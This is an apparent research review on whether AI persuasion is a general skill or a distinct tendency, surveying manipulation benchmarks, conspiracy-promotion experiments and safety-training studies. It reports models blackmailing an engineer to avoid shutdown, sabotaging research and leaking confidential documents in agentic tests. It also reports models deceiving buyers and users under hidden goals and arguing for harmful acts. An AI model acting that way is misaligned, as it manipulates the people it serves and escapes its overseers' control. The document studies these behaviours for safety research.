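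If the trained copy explained things worse, the researchers would need to find out whether it had lost the ability or had started slanting its explanations. Training can change what a model does without being asked. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), for example, fine-tuning a small model towards an evil persona led it to attempt harmful persuasion. Clearly instructing the copy to explain neutrally, or retraining it a little, would probably reveal whether it could still explain well.

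The closest existing experiment is in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, where Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had language models debate questions about short stories in front of a judge model that hadn't read them. They started with 35 prompts describing debating strategies. In each of 20 rounds, they kept the more successful half and had a model write variations on them. They ran one version that selected prompts for winning the debate and another that selected them for helping the judge find the right answer. The prompts selected for winning helped the judge at least as much on new questions, and their drop in performance from the practice questions to the new ones was up to 14% smaller.

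This is mild evidence that practice at persuading improves reasoning more widely, as the general-competence view predicts. But Reedi and colleagues changed only the prompts, not the models, and they measured the judge's answers rather than the debaters' ability to explain or teach. Deceptive strategies also overtook rational ones in the last two rounds of one run, so winning was beginning to depend less on informing the judge.

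Collecting the reactions of real listeners would be the expensive part. Hackenburg and colleagues have tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't let them share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. Other researchers would have to collect their own data.

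## Whether a model has a stable tendency to persuade, and how to measure it

If a safe model differs from an unsafe one mainly in when and how it persuades, evaluators need a way to measure that difference. A test before release helps only if the model behaves in roughly the same way afterwards, with other people and other goals. If manipulation is consistent in this way, a model that misleads customers in a sales test will also tend to mislead people in negotiations and debates. The largest experiment on this found almost no such consistency.

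### Six models in six tasks

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 13,590 scenarios in six simulated settings. They varied three pressures in each setting:

- **Instructions** ranged from forbidding manipulation to explicitly permitting it.
- **Incentives** for succeeding were absent, moderate or high.
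- **Difficulty** meant how much the model needed manipulation in order to succeed. A seller with a good product can simply describe it, but honesty about a defective one loses the sale.

| Task | What the model does | What the researchers measured | Strongest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | States how much it values a pot of 100 tokens, which two copies of the model split in proportion to their statements | Overstating by more than 10% | Incentives |
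| Village Commons | Gets 20 tokens in each of eight rounds and decides how many to put in a shared pot | Share of tokens it kept | Instructions |
| Debate | Argues for a falsehood against Claude Opus 4.7 before three AI jurors | Jurors moving towards its side | Difficulty |
| Sales | Answers a buyer's five factual questions | Misleading or false answers | Difficulty |
| Committee | Rates four candidates while secretly linked to one of them | Extra marks for that candidate | Difficulty |
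| Inbox Triage | Sorts 20 emails under a private rule that messages on one topic count against it | Burying that topic more than others | Instructions |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when the instructions permitted it, in each of the five tasks other than Inbox Triage, which they added later. The rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs. Four of the correlations were negative, and none was above 0.55. The most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

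On these figures, calling a model manipulative is almost uninformative unless the task is named. A company that chose the model with the best record in sales tests could get the worst one for debates. Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison independently supports this result, since its three manipulation tests agreed with one another at only 0.03. This is awkward for the general-competence view, because if there is no general propensity to manipulate, a developer would have to measure and train the model's behavior separately for each situation.

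But with only six models, a modest shared tendency could easily go undetected. The average correlation of 0.055 looks like chance, since the correlations among five random rankings of six models would typically average within about 0.14 of zero. The Village Commons ranking comes from only 18 games per model. The tasks also measure different things. Keeping tokens back isn't persuasion, because it needs no communication. Debate measures whether the jurors changed their minds, so a model could rank high because it argues well, regardless of its tendency to mislead.

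Weak agreement between single tasks is also compatible with a tendency that shows up over many of them. Psychologists who design questionnaires use a formula for the reliability of an average over *k* tests when any two of them correlate at *r*:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With an average correlation between tasks of r = 0.055, six tasks give a reliability of only 0.26. It would take about 69 tasks as varied as these to reach 0.8, a common standard for a dependable test. If the true correlation is zero, adding tasks will not raise the reliability.

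### Which pressures mattered

Zaman and colleagues found clearer patterns across pressures than across models. In the tasks where a model misrepresents facts about the world (Debate, Sales and Committee), difficulty had the most influence, 1.8 to 4 times that of the next strongest pressure. In the tasks where it misrepresents its own intentions or actions (Bargaining and Village Commons), incentives or instructions did.

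In a bargaining game, incentives changed how much most of the models lied. Suppose one copy of the model values the pot at 20 and the other at 80. If both are honest, the first gets 20 tokens. If it claims 80, it gets 50. In some games the researchers subtracted a penalty of 250 for a misstatement, more than the whole pot is worth. The five models that reason step by step before answering then almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3, the only model that doesn't reason this way, barely changed.

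Before running Inbox Triage, the researchers predicted that it would behave like the tasks about a model's own actions. The prediction held, since instructions had about six times the influence of difficulty. They also predicted that stating an incentive in the prompt would have little influence. This was true on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the stated incentive about as strongly as to the instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 responded to neither. The task groups contain only six tasks in total, and a statistical test that allowed for this found that the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.106).

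This partly answers the sceptic, because a propensity includes the circumstances in which a model does something, and those were fairly predictable even though the ranking of models was not. Some patterns in individual models also recurred. Llama 3.3 kept 42% of its tokens in Village Commons under the strictest instructions, and in Inbox Triage it buried about a fifth of the relevant messages despite an explicit rule against it. Claude Opus 4.7 buried almost none, even when allowed to. However, the researchers described most of these patterns after seeing the results, and patterns found that way often fail to recur.

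### A thousand scenarios of one kind

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found clear differences between models. It used 1,000 scenarios in which a user asks for help with a personal decision, such as choosing between a safe deposit and a riskier investment. The scenarios covered emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. Thirteen models played the adviser over four turns, and GPT-4o played the user. GPT-4o also gave each conversation up to 10 points for each of 15 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail.

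Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. Each scored significantly higher than each of the other nine models, and 28 of those 36 differences were large. The four didn't differ significantly from one another.

These results are compatible with a correlation of 0.055 across tasks, because a test can separate models reliably on one kind of task without showing how they would behave on another. The CogManip scenarios vary in topic but share a format, a simulated user and a judge, whereas Zaman and colleagues changed the whole situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both experiments, was in the top group in CogManip. In the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, when it had permission to manipulate, it kept 99.7% of its tokens in Village Commons but misled the buyer in Sales only 19% of the time.

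The CogManip differences may also reflect manipulation less than they seem to. The prompt gave each adviser a "hidden KPI" (a target to reach without mentioning it) and a description of the user's weaknesses, then asked it to plan how to reach the target. The test therefore measures willingness, perhaps mixed with skill, rather than unprompted persuasion. The judge could also read the adviser's private plan, and was told to score even subtle signs and not to give zeros lightly.

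When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score rose on one of the 15 strategies, hiding one's influence behind a neutral manner. The judge may therefore have marked some honest neutrality as concealment. The judge's scores correlated at 0.459 with those of human annotators, who also differed considerably among themselves. Averaging over 1,000 scenarios reduces the judge's random errors, but not a steady bias for or against one model's style.

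Yue and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' places on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies. The four models that manipulated most were all among the five highest rated. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, had a low manipulation score, and instructions to pursue a particular outcome hardly changed how well the simulated user resisted it. Capable models may be better at carrying out manipulative instructions, as the general-competence view predicts, but GPT-5.4's result suggests that a developer can build a capable model that doesn't carry them out.

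### A formula for a tendency

An average score for manipulation treats propensity like a capability, with a scale on which more is always more. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose different mathematics for the two. For capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* is how sharply success rises with ability. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always raises that chance.

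For a propensity, each task has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and the model does well when its tendency θ lies between them:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)².

In this formula, r = (u − l)/2 is half the width of the range, and a′ = a + e<sup>1/r</sup> − 1 makes the edges sharper when the range is narrow. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the range.

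Suppose a scale from −3 to +3 measures how hard a model pushes its own recommendation. A user who wants a neutral comparison of two pension plans needs a model between −1 and 1. A user with chest pain who doesn't want to call an ambulance needs a model between 1 and 3. With a = 1, both ranges have half-width r = 1 and a′ = 2.72. A model at 2 is too pushy for the pension question, and its chance of success on that question is σ(8.15) × σ(−2.72) / σ(2.72)² = 1.00 × 0.062 / 0.880, or about 7%.

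| θ | Capability task, difficulty 1 | Pension comparison, range −1 to 1 | Chest pain, range 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 100% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 73% | 7% | 100% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.5% | 57% |

A model at 0 does far better than a model at 2 on the pension question and far worse on the chest pain, so rankings by success can reverse between tasks even when every model's tendency is stable. This doesn't explain the 0.055, however, because Zaman and colleagues mostly ranked models by how much they manipulated, and a model with a stronger general tendency should manipulate more in every task.

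Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions easy enough that wrong answers would reflect the tendency and not a lack of ability. They found the value of θ that best fitted each model's answers, first without instructions and then with prompts pushing the model towards each level from −3 to +3.

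The twelve models differed noticeably without any instructions. On the risk scale, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is extremely reckless, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek variant scored 0.95. But prompts moved most models' scores up and down almost in step with the instructions. If propensity to persuade works the same way, an evaluator needs to know both a model's default and how far a user's prompt can shift it.

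Adding the tendencies to a set of 18 capability measures slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. On a set of questions, half of which had no answer, the average prediction score for models without an induced bias rose from 0.673 to 0.693, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. On real exams unrelated to the tendencies, the gain was 0.019 for exams the predictor hadn't seen and close to zero for exams it had. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more in social settings and long tasks, where persuasion mostly happens.

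### Twenty-eight tendencies

In October 2026 an overlapping team extended the method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which provides rating guides and questions for 28 propensities, grouped into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. The influence group contains altruism, cooperativeness, competitiveness, narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and answering beyond one's knowledge. None of the 28 is a propensity to persuade. Machiavellianism comes closest, but a model could openly press its opinions on people without being Machiavellian.

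GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions, each with three options: one that serves the stated goal, one that a biased model would choose, and one that is wrong for some other reason. Each question separates two neighbouring levels of the scale, such as +1 from +2. A newer model, GPT-5.1, estimated the range of levels at which the option that serves the goal is right, without seeing the intended range. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%.

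That is fair agreement for a first version, but a one-level difference is large when a question is meant to separate two neighbouring levels. The agreement is also between two models from one company and concerns what the questions measure. Romero and colleagues point out that it doesn't estimate any AI system's propensity.

A persuasion scale would need free-text tasks, because a multiple-choice question can show whether a model prefers to press a customer but not whether it slants a page of text. It would also need questions with limits on both sides. The intended range of every question in the battery extends to one end of the scale, so each question can detect either too much of a tendency or too little, but not both. Some of the most useful questions about persuasion would test for both, such as whether a model advising a smoker encourages quitting without bullying.

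### Persuasion nobody asked for

The manipulation tests described so far give the model a goal, and so does the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures how often models try to argue for harmful positions when asked. The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues also included conversations with no such instruction, and nearly every reply in them still contained a persuasive technique. If each of those replies was an attempt to persuade, models try to persuade unprompted almost all the time, leaving hardly any difference between them to measure.

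The breakdown by topic suggests that the count includes ordinary explanation as well. Logical appeals were most common in conversations that began with questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, appearing in 82% of replies, compared with 75.9% in conversations about politics. In one example, a model tells a student with depression that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. The researchers count this as social proof, a persuasive technique, but it could equally be an attempt to tell the student something true and comforting.

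Only 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions contained a persuasive technique, but this comparison with people has a similar problem. Models write long replies, and a longer text has more places for a technique to appear. If every sentence, whoever wrote it, had a 30% chance of containing one, a three-sentence comment would contain at least one 66% of the time and a twenty-sentence reply 99.9% of the time. Length alone could therefore produce a gap like the one Poungpeth and colleagues found.

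The mix of techniques is more informative than the total. Compared with the average across the five models, Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence, Qwen3 more positive emotion, and GPT-5 more framing. The mix hardly changed across 15 styles of user reply, from venting to arguing, but it changed a great deal with the topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of all replies. So models have recognisable styles, but the topic can matter as much as the model, much as in Zaman and colleagues' experiment.

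A more direct test of unprompted persuasion would look for slant. Evaluators could ask for a neutral comparison of two pension plans many times, swap the plans' names and order, and count how often the model recommends one plan anyway. They could also measure whether people's views change. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, reports that people who talked with a model changed their opinions, compared with a control group, even when the model had no instruction to argue for a side. The effect was stronger among people who initially disagreed with the model. Opinions changed without any clear attempt to persuade, and a purely informative conversation could have the same effect.

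### More manipulation without more effect

A high propensity to manipulate would be less worrying if it had no effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested the connection between propensity and effect in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and rated it again. They then had chances to act on their view, including with money. A control group read information cards that favoured one side in the same way.

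The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition, the researchers steered it by telling it to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, they left out the cues and told it not to invent information or deceive. It used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when steered and in 8.8% when not. On public policy, the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much they changed people's views.

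The steered model used manipulative cues more than three times as often, with no detectable gain in that area. Across the project, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. The results also differed between subjects and between countries, so a model's efficacy depends on its audience as well as its behaviour.

Ordinary arguments probably accounted for most of the persuasion in both conditions. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, an AI argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and its effect fell sharply when the researchers removed the facts from its replies. Warning people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect. Manipulative cues may also have worked on some people and put off others, or the experiments comparing the two conditions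 may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

If models persuade mainly through facts, the same skill serves explanation and persuasion, as the general-competence view holds, and evaluators can't use a count of manipulative cues to estimate how many minds a model would change. Akbulut and colleagues still think the count is useful. They distinguish harm to the outcome, such as a bad investment, from harm in the process, which happens whenever someone tries to bypass another person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. The 8.8% figure helps evaluators judge process harm, but it doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates in ordinary use, because even the unsteered model had a hidden goal.

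### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these studies of people, the conversation was about the disputed topic from the start. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it isn't. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used either an ordinary chatbot or one that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Some users of the ordinary chatbot also had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

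The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, so a difference as small as 0.034 could be little more than chance.

The covert chatbot was designed to argue for this one policy at every natural opening, so its propensity to persuade on it was very strong, but its efficacy was close to zero. Openings may have been rare. If only one user in ten had a conversation about the policy, and each of those users moved by the full 0.36, the average would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. Or most users may have raised the topic but taken little notice of an aside in the middle of another request. Evaluators could distinguish the two explanations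 by counting how often the policy came up and comparing users who raised it often with users who never did, though people who often talk about economics may also hold firmer views.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. That reasoning applies to users who would rather talk about something else. But when a user asks a chatbot which party has the better tax plan, the risk of persuasion depends on whether the model compares the plans or argues for one.

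## Whether training can change when a model persuades but not how well

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to compare the parties' tax plans when a user asks which is better, and to argue for one of them only when a user wants a debate speech. If persuasion is general competence put to a purpose, post-training should be able to teach this without making the model a worse debater. On this view, developers should also be able to teach a model to refuse some persuasive tasks, use only honest means in others, and not try to persuade anyone unless asked, all without reducing its ability to persuade.

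The prediction would fail if safety training made a model bad at persuading even when it tried. The prediction covers only training meant to restrain a model, not training aimed at persuasive skill.

### Refusing to persuade

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, designed the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure willingness alone. They argued that an attempt that fails in a test may still work on somebody more vulnerable, so evaluators should count attempts whether or not they succeed. Each test conversation has three roles:

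- The persuader is the model under test. Its instructions are to convince a user of some statement, arguing as if its life depended on it.
- The listener is GPT-4o, playing a person whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100.
- The judge, also GPT-4o, decides whether each of the persuader's messages tries to change the listener's mind. A smaller model picks out explicit refusals.

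The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control, and acts almost everyone considers terrible. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives examples ranging from "Cake is better than pie" to "You should abduct individuals for ransom."

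Every model argued for the harmless statements, and most also argued for controversial positions, conspiracy theories and weaker human control. They differed much more on the terrible acts. OpenAI's o3 almost always refused, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o did so more than half the time.

The researchers then turned the same 100 terrible acts into requests for direct help. GPT-4o refused all 100, though it had tried to talk the listener into 59 of the acts. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o's safety training included many requests for harmful help and few for harmful persuasion. If so, its refusals depended more on the form of the request than on the harm.

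The judge is fairly reliable at telling whether a message attempts to persuade. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages, and on 77% of messages about terrible acts. When Kowal and colleagues tried five judges and two listeners, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the terrible acts ranged from 56% to 74%.

However, when the researchers instructed models to persuade with varying intensity on a 100-point scale, the judge's ratings of that intensity were barely better than guesses. The test therefore counts a half-hearted argument the same as a brilliant one, and it can't show whether a model that refuses is still able to persuade. It also doesn't cover unprompted persuasion.

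### Newer models

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for terrible acts less than 10% of the time. They also refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and human control, which earlier models from the same companies had almost never refused.

Gemini moved the other way. In response to the first results, Google made a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro much less willing to argue for terrible acts, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every such request. It still complied with 75% when the researchers removed the lines about a research study and about arguing for its life. Gemini 3 Pro made an attempt about 90% of the time on the low reasoning setting and about 25% on the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both.

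Models from all three companies became more capable over this period, but two companies' models became less willing to argue for terrible acts while Google's became more willing. This suggests that willingness depends on what a developer trains and tests for, not just on capability. It doesn't show that willingness changed independently of skill. In its own tests, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to manipulate than earlier models, but found no clear evidence that it had more effect on people. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing a belief had roughly doubled on average, but that the tests were too small to establish an increase.

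Refusals may also be shallow. A small amount of further training removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals, as Harding and Sharadin would expect. To check whether a model that refuses to persuade has kept its full ability to do so, researchers need to measure its effect on people.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured both how often models tried to persuade people and how much people's beliefs changed. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model secretly instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. Afterwards, everyone whose model had argued for the theory talked to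 a second AI that corrected the false claims.

The first three studies used GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Conversations in which it argued for the theory when asked | Change in belief when asked to argue for | Change in belief when asked to argue against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 1,092 | 97% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | 97% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | 818 | 85% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

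Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories almost as effectively as the version without refusals, and the 1.7-point difference could be due to chance. Safety training doesn't seem to have stopped the standard model from promoting them or made it less persuasive when it did.

This fits the prediction, but it is a weak test. Standard GPT-4o hardly ever refused in this study, so the results are little evidence of whether a model's persuasive ability survives restraint. The researchers also chose an altered version whose answers were about as good as the original's, which makes similar results less surprising. A model that often declines would be more informative. On the False Claim test, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the models that declined most tended to persuade best when they did try.

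After the corrections, participants in the first two studies believed the theory slightly less than they had before talking to any AI. That is encouraging, but reversing the harm required an immediate and detailed correction, which people outside a study rarely get.

### An instruction to be accurate

In the first two studies, the researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. In the third, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. When it promoted a theory, the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6.

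Some of the fall came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as asked, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief among those participants fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, GPT-4o did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall fall largely to the first group of conversations. Their figures imply that the two groups contributed about equally, although the theories GPT-4o agreed to promote may have differed from those it didn't.

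The second change is the main objection to the idea that training can alter when a model persuades but not how well. GPT-4o was trying to persuade in those conversations but persuaded less, so a rule about honesty seems to have reduced its capability. A developer who trained the same honesty into a model might expect the same loss, and how well the model persuades would then depend partly on its honesty.

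### Barring a tool without removing it

One reply is that the rule stopped GPT-4o from using a tool that it still had. A car dealer who forbids the staff to lie about mileage may sell fewer cars, but the staff still know how to lie. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, success under some conditions is enough for a model to have a capability, and GPT-4o moved people by 11.9 points without the instruction. The instruction changed nothing inside the model, so its capability was the same in both studies and only its efficacy fell.

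This reply seems right for an instruction in a prompt, but less clearly right for training, which changes the model. The fourth study, with 1,272 participants, offers some evidence about training, because its four models had their companies' normal safety training and permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told them to promote a theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
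|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%. People who talked to it came away believing the theory 14 points less on average. Its training had evidently not made it a poor persuader in the direction it chose, as the general-competence view predicts. The evidence has a large gap, though, because GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only a few dozen conversations, too few to show how well it could do so if a determined user got it to try.

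GPT-5.2 would be a difficult case for Harding and Sharadin's analysis if no prompt could ever get it to argue dishonestly. In practice, evaluators can't easily rule out that some prompt would work, so they are safer assuming that the skill remains.

Who controls the model determines how much it matters that a tool is barred rather than removed. A company that wanted to spread a false story could leave out the accuracy instruction, and Costello and colleagues think most current models would then comply and probably succeed. Someone using a product whose maker has included the instruction faces a less persuasive model.

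### Whether only false conclusions suffer

Another reply is that honesty weakens a model only when it argues for something false. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, the accuracy instruction reduced its effect only from 12.9 points to 11.0, a difference that could be due to chance. There were few false claims for the instruction to remove, since only 4.5% of the standard model's claims against the theories were false, compared with 4.0% under the instruction. When the model argued for the theories, the false share fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

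An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true. An honest advocate for a false theory has less evidence to draw on, so the loss may be due more to the task than to the advocate's skill.

This reply seems stronger than the first, because it explains why the accuracy rule reduced persuasion when the model argued for theories but not when it argued against them. It also makes the loss look like something a developer would want. But the margin of error for arguing against theories under the rule runs from 8.7 to 13.3 points, so the rule could have reduced persuasion by a few points there too.

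Many political questions have no true or false answer. Whether police should use facial recognition is partly a matter of values, and an honest model can argue either side. In the British experiments, changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate, so a strict accuracy rule might also make models somewhat less persuasive on questions like this one.

An honesty rule also leaves a model much room to mislead, because it can choose suggestive true facts and leave out their context. GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when instructed to be accurate. In the quarter of conversations where the claims in favor of a theory were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three studies.

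To take an example from outside the study, the US Army sprayed a chemical over St Louis in the 1950s to study how a biological attack might spread. A model arguing that aircraft trails are a secret government poison could mention this without saying anything false, while leaving out that ordinary aircraft trails are mostly ice. Honesty therefore has to cover the impression a whole argument gives, which is much harder to write into a rule than the accuracy of single claims.

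Among the three models in the fourth study that usually complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and their margins of error overlap. Still, the result suggests that a capable model may not need many lies to promote a false theory, in which case an accuracy rule would restrain such a model less than it restrained GPT-4o.

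In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the model was told to argue against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it was told to argue for the theory, that share rose by at most 8.8 points with any of the four models, even though the models were allowed to lie. Models may therefore be better at getting people to believe false conclusions than at getting people to spread them.

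### Whether restraint carries over to new situations

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so honesty or restraint counts as a general change in when and how a model persuades only if it carries over to cases outside the training. GPT-4o's refusals to help with crimes did not carry over to encouraging them. Claude may show a similar boundary, since Opus 4.5 almost never argued for terrible acts while its successor, Opus 4.6, argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations. But that difference could reflect Anthropic's choice of which topics to restrict rather than a failure of the training to carry over.

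Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how Claude acts on its own in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down, sabotage a research project, or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, attributed this mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had been ordinary chat without tools, and good behavior in chat had not carried over to acting alone.

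The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas, but this reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples to about 1%. However, training directly on such dilemmas didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had given this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

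Training on conversations that looked nothing like the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. They matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much training text, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. Most of the benefit depended on Claude rewriting its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

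The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents lasted through later training.

These results suggest that a developer who wants a model to persuade honestly should teach it why manipulation is wrong as well as showing it examples of honest sales pitches. This is an inference, because none of these tests measured persuasion. Blackmail puts pressure on a person, but recognising it as wrong is much easier than noticing that a comparison of two pension plans has become slanted.

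Other researchers have found less carry-over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar method, in which a model reads documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its post-training. The effects tended to disappear once the model learned to reason step by step, and they did not extend to realistic tests of the model chatting or acting on its own. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

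In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained a small OpenAI model to have a particular character and then to follow a set of principles. The resulting models refused almost all harmful requests in chat. But in examples from a test where they could act on their own, two of them sent confidential documents to an outsider, while the original model declined. These examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still act harmfully elsewhere.

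Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing on behalf of an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. The update came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic, which makes it hard to read the earlier success as a general solution. The two are compatible, though, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalize but the most obvious kind does not.

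Restraint may also fade as developers train a model further. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which AI agents developed training fixes for ten kinds of bad behavior. The fixes improved the models' scores on the target tests without making them less capable, as the general-competence view predicts for restraint in general. But the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Later training could reward a model for winning debates or closing sales, which would work against its restraint in persuading people.

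A direct test for persuasion could follow the design that worked for blackmail. Researchers would train a model to advise human salespeople and campaigners on where honest persuasion ends, then make the model itself the seller of a defective product, with a reason to hide the defect. They would also need to have it sell a good product. If it sold the good product as well as before and told buyers about the defect in the bad one, it would have learned restraint without losing skill.

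## What follows for the order in which AI abilities are developed

Training a model to hold back its persuasive skill does not remove the skill, so a cautious developer might prefer to delay developing it until people have better defences. Bostrom recommends this for dangerous technologies, under the name "differential technological development".

If persuasion is a distinct skill, developers can apply Bostrom's principle directly. They could build models that reason, write and teach well now, and postpone training models on people's reactions until fact-checking tools are in common use. If persuasion is general competence, they could postpone it only by postponing the whole model, but they could still follow the other half of the principle and speed up defences.

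On the intermediate position, developers can postpone only the part of persuasive ability that special practice adds. The British experiments allow a rough estimate of how long the delay would be. Choosing replies with a reward model added 0.6 points to the effect of companies' own models, and ten times more computing power added about 1.6. So about 2.4 times as much computing power (10<sup>0.6/1.6</sup>) would make up for the lack of a reward model. If we assume, for illustration, that the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold a year, that would take seven or eight months. For open models, where the reward model added 2.3 points, the factor is about 27 and the delay is nearly two and a half years.

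These figures are rough. Among companies' own models, the estimated effect of scale was only 0.3 points and could be zero, in which case the delay would be much longer. But a delay of seven months would leave little time to prepare the public.

### A hazard that developers can leave out

With dangerous biology, developers may be able to hold back one ability and keep the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons from the training data. Their filter worked in three steps:

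1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous.

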